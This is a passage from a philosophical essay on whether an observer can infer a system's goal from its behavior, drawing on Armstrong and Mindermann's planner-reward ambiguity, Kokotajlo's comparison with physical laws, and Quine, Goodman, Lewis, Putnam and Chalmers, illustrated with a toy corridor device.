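So far we have assumed that the observer knows the planner. If the list of candidate planners is short, experiments can help identify the right one. Suppose a device stays in cell 1 of the ordinary corridor, although cell 3 is better. It may be short-sighted, with the rewards (5, 0, 10), or it may plan perfectly and have the rewards (9.5, 0, 10). Amin and Singh's gamble can distinguish these explanations. In cell 1, we offer the device a press that sends it permanently to cell 3 with a probability of 70 percent and otherwise permanently to cell 2. The short-sighted device takes the gamble because the average reward at the next step is 7, compared with 5 for staying. The far-sighted device stays because staying gives a total of 95, compared with an average total of 70 for the gamble.

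If any planner is possible, experiments don't help identify the goal, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about one environment also applies to several. When all planners were equally probable, the device's policy in one corridor had a probability of 1/27 under every goal. Its policies in two corridors together have a probability of 1/729 under every goal, so seeing both still doesn't change how probable the observer considers each goal.

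Excluding planners that ignore the reward doesn't solve the problem, because the sign-flipped explanation still fits the behavior. A device that gets negative reward at cell 3 and chooses actions that minimize its reward also presses Right before the swap and Left after it.

Experiment therefore removes some of the ambiguities and leaves others:

| Ambiguity | Whether new environments remove it |
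|---|---|
| Reaching a cell or making certain presses | Yes, if the device knows what its buttons do |
| Being in cell 3 or as far right as possible | Yes, with a fourth cell |
| Potential shaping | Yes, if rewards depend only on the state and action and the environments differ enough; otherwise the discount factor must change |
| The size of a perfect maximizer's rewards, or a constant added to all of them | No |
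| A reward of zero everywhere | No, unless we assume how the device chooses between equally good actions |
| Rewards for things the device can't influence | No, until it can influence them |
| Different beliefs with compensating utilities | No, unless we assume what it knows or how the value of a prize varies |
| Different planners with compensating rewards | No, unless we limit the possible planners |

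Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Doubling a device's rewards doesn't change its choices between lotteries, and most people would say that it doesn't change its goal either. But suppose one device aims to be in cell 3, and another aims to avoid cell 3 but always chooses the worst action for doing so. They have different goals, yet they behave the same in every corridor.

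## Whether the need for assumptions makes purpose relative to the observer

Two devices that behave identically in every corridor can have different goals only if having a goal involves more than behaving in a certain way. Someone who thinks purposes are relative to the observer will deny that it does. On this view, "it seeks cell 3" and "it hates cell 3 but is as bad as possible at avoiding it" describe the same device, and the observer chooses between them.

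### The missing premise

The argument for this view is short:

1. Several different goals fit everything that a system does or would do.
2. Only an observer's assumptions choose among these goals.
3. The system therefore has a goal only relative to an observer.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2, because step 2 is about how people arrive at an answer and step 3 is about what makes an answer true. Two surveyors who know only a rectangular field's area will get different widths if they assume different lengths, but the field has only one width, so at least one of them is wrong.

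To reach step 3, the argument needs the further premise that nothing except behavior and the observer's assumptions could make one of the goals the right one. The corresponding premise about the field is false, because the field has a length whether or not anyone has measured it. The obvious other things that could make a goal the right one are how the system works inside, how it came to be that way, and what it feels, if it feels anything. Glanville came close to the premise when he said that nobody can get inside a system to check its goal while remaining outside it, but his claim is only about what people can check.

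Even with the missing premise added, step 3 doesn't follow immediately. If nothing makes one goal the right one, the system may have no goal. The rival descriptions may also express the same fact in different words, like one temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. A relativist has to rule out both possibilities before concluding that the system has different goals for different observers.

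### When physicists conclude that there is no fact

Throughout science, data fit more than one theory, and scientists rarely conclude from this that the things they study are observer-relative. Nobody thought that Venus's mass was relative to an astronomer's assumptions, for example, although it was hard to determine. At a given distance from the Sun, a planet's orbit hardly depends on its mass. If Venus had twice its mass, its year of 225 days would be only about 24 seconds shorter. Venus also has no moon whose orbit would reveal its mass, so until the Mariner 2 spacecraft flew past in 1962, astronomers had to estimate it from the planet's slight pull on other planets.

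But Newton's laws also leave open whether the universe as a whole stands still or drifts in one direction at 100 kilometres per second. No spacecraft could measure this, because the laws predict the same relative motions in both cases. Newton believed there was a fact about this, but most physicists have since concluded that there isn't.

So underdetermination sometimes means that there is no fact. Astronomers could say that measuring how much Venus bends the path of an object passing close to it would settle the planet's mass, but by Newton's own laws, nothing would settle the drift. A relativist about goals therefore has to show that goals are like the drift. The existence of rival hypotheses can't show this, because there were rival hypotheses about the mass of Venus too.

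### Kokotajlo's comparison with laws of nature

Daniel Kokotajlo used physics to argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning proves too much. They split a policy into a planner and a reward function. Physicists similarly split the history of the universe into laws of nature and initial conditions. If C is the initial conditions, L the laws and E everything that happens, then L(C) = E.

Two degenerate pairs of initial conditions and laws give the same history. In one, the universe begins empty and the only law is that E happens. In the other, the initial conditions already contain all of E and the laws do nothing. Adding a little code to the simplest correct pair produces either one, so both are almost as simple as that pair, just as the indifferent and greedy pairs were for a policy.

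For example, if we round gravity to 10 metres per second squared, a dropped ball has fallen 5, 20 and 45 metres after one, two and three seconds. Thrown downward at 10 metres per second, it would have fallen 15, 40 and 75 metres. A "law" that just lists 5, 20 and 45 gives the same distances however the ball starts. So a degenerate split of physics gives wrong answers about what would have happened, as a degenerate reward gives wrong answers about what someone wants. Kokotajlo thought that if Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning ruled out using simplicity to find preferences, it would also rule out using it to find the laws of nature. He doubted that many philosophers of science, even those who already agreed with that conclusion, would accept it because of this argument.

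Armstrong replied that physicists mostly want to predict what happens in actual and counterfactual circumstances, which is like learning someone's policy. With unlimited data and reasoning power, they would succeed. But someone who knows a person's whole policy still has to split it, and more data won't help. Kokotajlo answered that physicists want their split too, to work out what would have happened under other conditions, and would still want it if they knew everything that will ever happen.

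A commenter on their exchange pointed out a more useful difference, which is that the history of the universe contains many cases of the same laws acting on different states, whereas a person's policy is a single case of one planner acting on one reward function. This is a good reason to expect more trouble with people than with physics, but it doesn't apply to every system that has a goal. Turning a thermostat's dial changes its target but not the rest of its mechanism, so we can watch the same planner pursue many goals. A description in which the dial sets the target then covers every setting, while one that attributes all the behavior to the wiring has to treat the dial as another input.

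Armstrong also pointed out that simplicity can't distinguish a planner and reward from their negatives. Since simplicity works well in other sciences, he concluded that preferences really are different. However, physics has the same kind of sign flip. If everyone swapped the words "positive" and "negative" for electric charges and adjusted the equations to match, every prediction would stay the same. Physicists don't see this as a failure of simplicity, because they regard the two versions as one theory in two notations.

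If goals are like charges, then "seeks cell 3 competently" and "avoids cell 3 as badly as possible" describe the same fact about a device. That would be hard for Armstrong to accept, since someone who wants to help the device would do opposite things under the two descriptions. But in the same exchange he denied that the split into planner and reward is a natural fact about the world, and compared the split to Dennett's intentional stance. *preferences as an instinctive stance* adds that people take Dennett's stance to predict behavior, whereas they take a "preference stance" to work out what someone prefers so that they can satisfy it. Armstrong's own view of the split is therefore closer to relativism than the proofs require.

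### Quine on translation

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the best-known reason to think that psychology differs from physics in this respect. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist working on an unknown language. A speaker says "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, so the linguist translates it as "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached parts of a rabbit, so "gavagai" might instead mean "undetached rabbit part".

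The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, the answer seems to favor "rabbit", because the ear and the foot are different parts. But the linguist also had to translate the speaker's word for "is the same as". If that word means "belongs with", then "gavagai" can still mean a rabbit part. Changing the translation of one expression makes up for changing the translation of another, just as changing the planner makes up for changing the reward.

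Quine concluded that the choice between rival translations has no right answer. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* explains that he meant there is no fact for linguists to find, not that foreign sentences are hard to interpret or that linguists never have enough evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* applies the same conclusion to whole sentences and to what single words refer to.

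Quine accepted that data underdetermine physics too, but he thought translation was different. Two rival theories in physics disagree about how the physical world is arranged, so at most one of them is right, even if nobody can tell which. Two rival translations are compatible with exactly the same arrangement of every particle in the universe, and he thought no further fact could make one of them correct.

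We can apply his test to goals by asking whether all the physical facts about a system could leave its goal undetermined. In the corridor, the physical facts often settle the goal. One device might store the number 3, compare it with its current cell's number, and press a button that reduces the difference. Another might store a list of three presses, one for each cell. Both press Right, Right and Stay, but opening them up would reveal different parts connected in different ways. This is underdetermination by behavior, as with the mass of Venus, and the physical facts remove it.

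The test is more worrying when applied to people. Even with a complete description of a shopper's brain, we could ask whether paying more for chocolate after seeing a high number is a bias or a taste. Kokotajlo suspected, despite his criticism, that simplicity isn't enough to infer preferences. He expected the simplest account of a person's behavior to have many components that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward. People would then argue about which components a machine should be faithful to and which it should improve on, and the arguments might depend on philosophical or subjective considerations. If he is right, some questions about people's goals have no answer by Quine's test.

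But Quine's argument also needs a further premise, his view that only speakers' dispositions to speak bear on whether a translation is correct. Someone who thinks that words have meanings partly because of what happens in speakers' heads will reject this. *Determinacy of Translation* compares the idea that other people mean "undetached rabbit part" with the idea that newly observed electrons might have a positive charge. Both are logically possible, but we have no reason to take either seriously. The paper treats indeterminacy as even less credible in psychology than in physics, because each of us also knows from the inside what we mean.

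That is persuasive about rabbits, and also about someone who lifts a glass of water and knows that she wants a drink. It doesn't help much with the chocolate, since the shopper probably doesn't notice that the number affected her. Introspection seems to reveal goals that were never much in doubt, but not to help us tell a preference from a mistake.

### Goodman's "grue"

Anyone who hopes to use simplicity to choose among goals also has to explain where simplicity comes from. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how much it depends on vocabulary. A thing is *grue* if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for the first emerald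 dug up after that date.

Which words seem simple depends on the language we start with. We could object that "grue" is complicated because its definition includes a date. But let *bleen* mean the reverse, blue if examined before the date and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before the date and otherwise bleen.

The same thing can happen with goals. Suppose the corridor device has always gone to cell 3, and let "thrun" mean cell 3 until the end of 2030 and cell 1 afterwards. In a language where "thrun" is a basic word, the goal of being at thrun takes fewer symbols to state than the goal of being in cell 3.

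A mathematical result limits this problem but doesn't remove it. For any two programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same object differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that this constant can be arbitrarily large and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

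A large constant matters less when the rival hypotheses make different predictions. If a language favors a rival by 20 bits, twenty observations that are each twice as likely under the true hypothesis cancel that advantage. In the case of thrun, one look at the device in 2031 should be enough. But the competent planner and its sign-flipped version assign the same probability as each other to every observation, so no observation can change the advantage a language gives one of them. For hypotheses like these, the observer's choice of language determines the answer, unless something else makes one language better than another.

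### Lewis's two remedies

David Lewis, another American philosopher, proposed two things that might do so. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), he imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and want to know what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis thought several principles constrain the answer. For example, Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does, and they should be roughly what someone with his life and evidence ought to believe and desire.

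These constraints exclude the sign-flipped explanation. If Karl hated everything that he reliably brings about, his desires would make no sense of his behavior. Lewis regarded such principles as part of our common-sense theory of persons, which gives words like "desire" their meaning. On this account, someone who says that a device wants to avoid cell 3 and always does the opposite is misusing the word "want" rather than proposing a rival hypothesis that nobody can refute.

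An observer has built the assumption into the word, as a relativist could reply, but that doesn't make the goal relative to the observer. People decided what "mountain" means, and some use it only for peaks above 600 metres. By that standard a 450-metre hill isn't a mountain, but the hill's height doesn't depend on the people who set the standard.

The other principle partly brings the observer back in, because the interpreter's standards determine what Karl "ought" to desire. Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, and even within one person, suggests that two interpreters could apply Lewis's principles carefully and still disagree about which of Karl's habits are mistakes. Lewis was confident that this wouldn't happen on a large scale. He wrote that if someone proved that the known constraints allowed two perfect interpretations of Karl,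 it would only show that we hadn't found all the constraints. He acknowledged that this was a statement of faith, and the opposite would be just as easy to believe.

Lewis's second remedy, in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), addresses grue. He saw that making sense of behavior isn't enough, because strange beliefs can make up for strange desires. He proposed that some properties are more *natural* than others, regardless of language, and that things sharing a natural property really resemble each other. A green emerald examined in time and a sapphire that is never examined are both grue, but that doesn't make them physically alike. Other things being equal, an interpretation is better if it has Karl thinking about natural properties, and so about green rather than grue.

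By this standard, being in cell 3 is a better candidate for a goal than being at thrun. If natural properties exist, they are a counterexample to the missing premise, because they favor some ascriptions over others and are neither behavior nor an observer's assumption. But they don't help with the sign flip, since wanting to be in cell 3 and wanting to avoid it concern the same cell. They also don't distinguish being in cell 3 from being as far to the right as possible. Not everyone believes in natural properties, and some who reject triviality arguments have looked for other ways to answer them.

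### Whether a rock runs every program

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about computers. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. By his argument, a rock implements an automaton that alternates between states A and B over the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because changing radiation from its surroundings always affects it slightly. We can therefore let "A" stand for all the states it passes through in the odd-numbered minutes and "B" for those in the even-numbered minutes, so that the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA.

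In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. Some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same formal structure as the word processor WordStar, so by the standard definition of computation the wall is running WordStar. If the wall is big enough, it is running every other program too.

According to *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, virtually everyone who writes about the subject rejects this conclusion because it would make it trivial to say that something computes. That is a good reason to look for a mistake, but it doesn't identify one. The philosopher Jack Copeland objected that Putnam chooses his labels after the fact, to fit whatever the object did, so the computation comes from the person choosing the labels rather than from the object. Similarly, someone who gives the number 1 to a system's actual history and calls this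 its utility function is supplying the goal after the fact.

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) argued that Putnam had matched only one run of the automaton. If state A leads to state B under the automaton's rules, the object must go to B however it gets into A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) gives the example of a rock that warms up in the morning sun. If we label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock seems to act as a NOT gate, a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. But at the same temperature in the evening, the rock would cool down instead, so it doesn't follow the gate's rule.

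Chalmers then showed that this requirement still excludes very little. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably runs through a series of states, and a dial, which stays at whatever setting someone gives it. Each dial setting begins a new series. We can label the states in one series for each way the automaton might start, so that the labels match even the transitions that never happen. He thought most objects probably contain both parts, since a mark on a rock can serve as a dial.

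Fewer systems can implement an automaton that responds to inputs, because a system such as the rock would have to respond to them too. But Chalmers compared a program that always answers 0 with one that tests whether its input is prime, then answers 0 in either case. He found that any device that runs the first program also runs the second, if it has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs.

His solution was to require separate parts. In a *combinatorial-state automaton*, each state consists of several components, and the rules specify how each component depends on the others. To implement it, an object must have a separate region for each component, and the regions must affect one another as the rules specify, in every combination of component states. An object without the right internal structure could still meet these conditions if each region recorded the state of all the others, but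 with three components the record would triple at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. No object anyone will ever encounter can hold a record that large, so only objects with the right internal structure implement a complicated automaton of this kind.

### How far the reply carries over to goals

Chalmers's successive repairs have close counterparts for goals. Matching a single run is as easy as finding a utility function for a single history. Considering counterfactual behavior excludes more goals, but only if the reward can't depend on the circumstances. Letting it depend on them is equivalent to using a new dial setting for each series.

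Putnam argued that any object with the right input-output behavior implements every automaton with that behavior, so running a program would be nothing more than behaving as if one ran it. If the same were true of goals, nothing inside a system could favor one of the goals that fit its behavior over the others, and the relativist would have most of the missing premise. Chalmers replies that the inside of a system has its own structure, which we can discover by changing one part at a time.

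The two devices that press Right, Right and Stay illustrate this. Changing the first device's stored number from 3 to 1 changes all three presses, to Stay, Left and Left, so it now goes to cell 1 from anywhere. Changing one entry in the second device's list changes only one press. If the entry for cell 2 becomes Left, a device that starts in cell 1 goes back and forth between cells 1 and 2. So only the first device has a part that redirects everything it does toward a new place. Anyone who makes these changes will get the same results, whatever they assumed beforehand.

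This removes the indifferent planner as a description of the first device, as long as we require the stored number to be its reward. It doesn't remove the sign flip, because we can read the stored number as the cell the device wants to reach or as the cell it wants to avoid but always fails to. Computation has the same ambiguity. Suppose a circuit's output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. If high stands for 1, the circuit computes AND. If high stands for 0, it computes OR, because its output is then 0 only when both inputs are 0.

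Chalmers accepts that computation is observer-relative in a weak sense. Most objects implement several automata, and people choose which one to talk about, but each description is objectively true or false of the object. This view works well for circuits, since an engineer can accept that a circuit computes AND under one labelling and OR under the other. It is harder to accept for wants, because a friend deciding whether to take Karl to the seaside needs to know whether he would like it, and "yes under one labelling" doesn't answer that. For a person there may be a further fact, since being where you want to be presumably feels different from being where you hate to be. For a corridor device that feels nothing, it is hard to see what the further fact could be, apart from what we mean by "want".

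Searle would not accept Chalmers's position even for circuits. He granted that a stricter definition of computation could probably avoid the result that every wall runs every program, but he thought the deeper problem was that people assign computation to physical states rather than discovering it in them. We might find a natural object with the shape of a chair, he said, but it would function as a chair only relative to someone who used it or regarded it as one.

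This gives little support to relativism about goals. Searle contrasts computers with thermostats, which people define by their physical effects, and he says that a person doing long division really is following rules, which explains what she does. On his view, an observer supplies a computer's program but not a person's intentions. Chalmers questions whether anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural physical states that would help against Putnam, so his reply does not depend on Lewis's second remedy. Peter Godfrey-Smith's proposal is closer to Lewis's, since it requires physical states that share a label to be physically similar.

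Some philosophers object to relying on counterfactuals at all. Bishop does so in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers. Chalmers himself mentions a version of the worry that concerns consciousness. Blocking a connection in a currently inactive part of a person's brain changes what the brain would have done in some circumstances, but it is hard to believe that it changes the person's experience.

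Goals raise a similar question. Suppose someone cuts the wire to the Left button while the first device is on its way to cell 3. The device wasn't going to press Left, so its actual behavior stays the same, but the cut would keep it from reaching cell 3 if someone later swapped the motors. Cutting the wire doesn't seem to change the device's target, only the circumstances in which the device would reach it. If so, even counterfactual behavior is only evidence of a goal, and the missing premise is false for devices like this one.

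### What would decide each case

The results therefore support different conclusions. Some show that a definition of purpose excludes nothing, and others show that a system's purpose has to be determined from something other than its behavior. Only a few leave open whether there is any fact about what its purpose is.

| Result | What it shows | What further fact would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Every finite deterministic machine minimizes some quantity on its way to an equilibrium or cycle | The definition is empty | Whether a separate part compares the present state with a reference value and corrects the difference |
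| Every behavior maximizes some utility function | The definition is empty, unless someone limits in advance what utility may depend on | Whether one function of the limited kind also fits what the system would do in other circumstances |
| Several rewards that rank the cells differently make the same policy optimal | Evidence is missing | What the device does in a longer corridor or in a gamble between cells, or which rewards its program stores |
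| Doubling a perfect maximizer's rewards changes none of its choices | There may be no fact | Perhaps nothing, unless larger rewards correspond to something else, such as stronger feelings |
| Every reward fits the policy, given a suitable planner | Evidence is missing, if the system stores its goal in a separate part | Which part, when someone changes it, redirects all of the system's behavior toward a new goal |
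| A planner and reward fit exactly as well as their negatives | There may be no fact beyond what "want" means | How the outcome feels to the system, if it feels anything |
| The same habit can be a taste or a bias | There may be no fact | What the person would think of the habit once she understood it, if her answer didn't depend on how someone asked |
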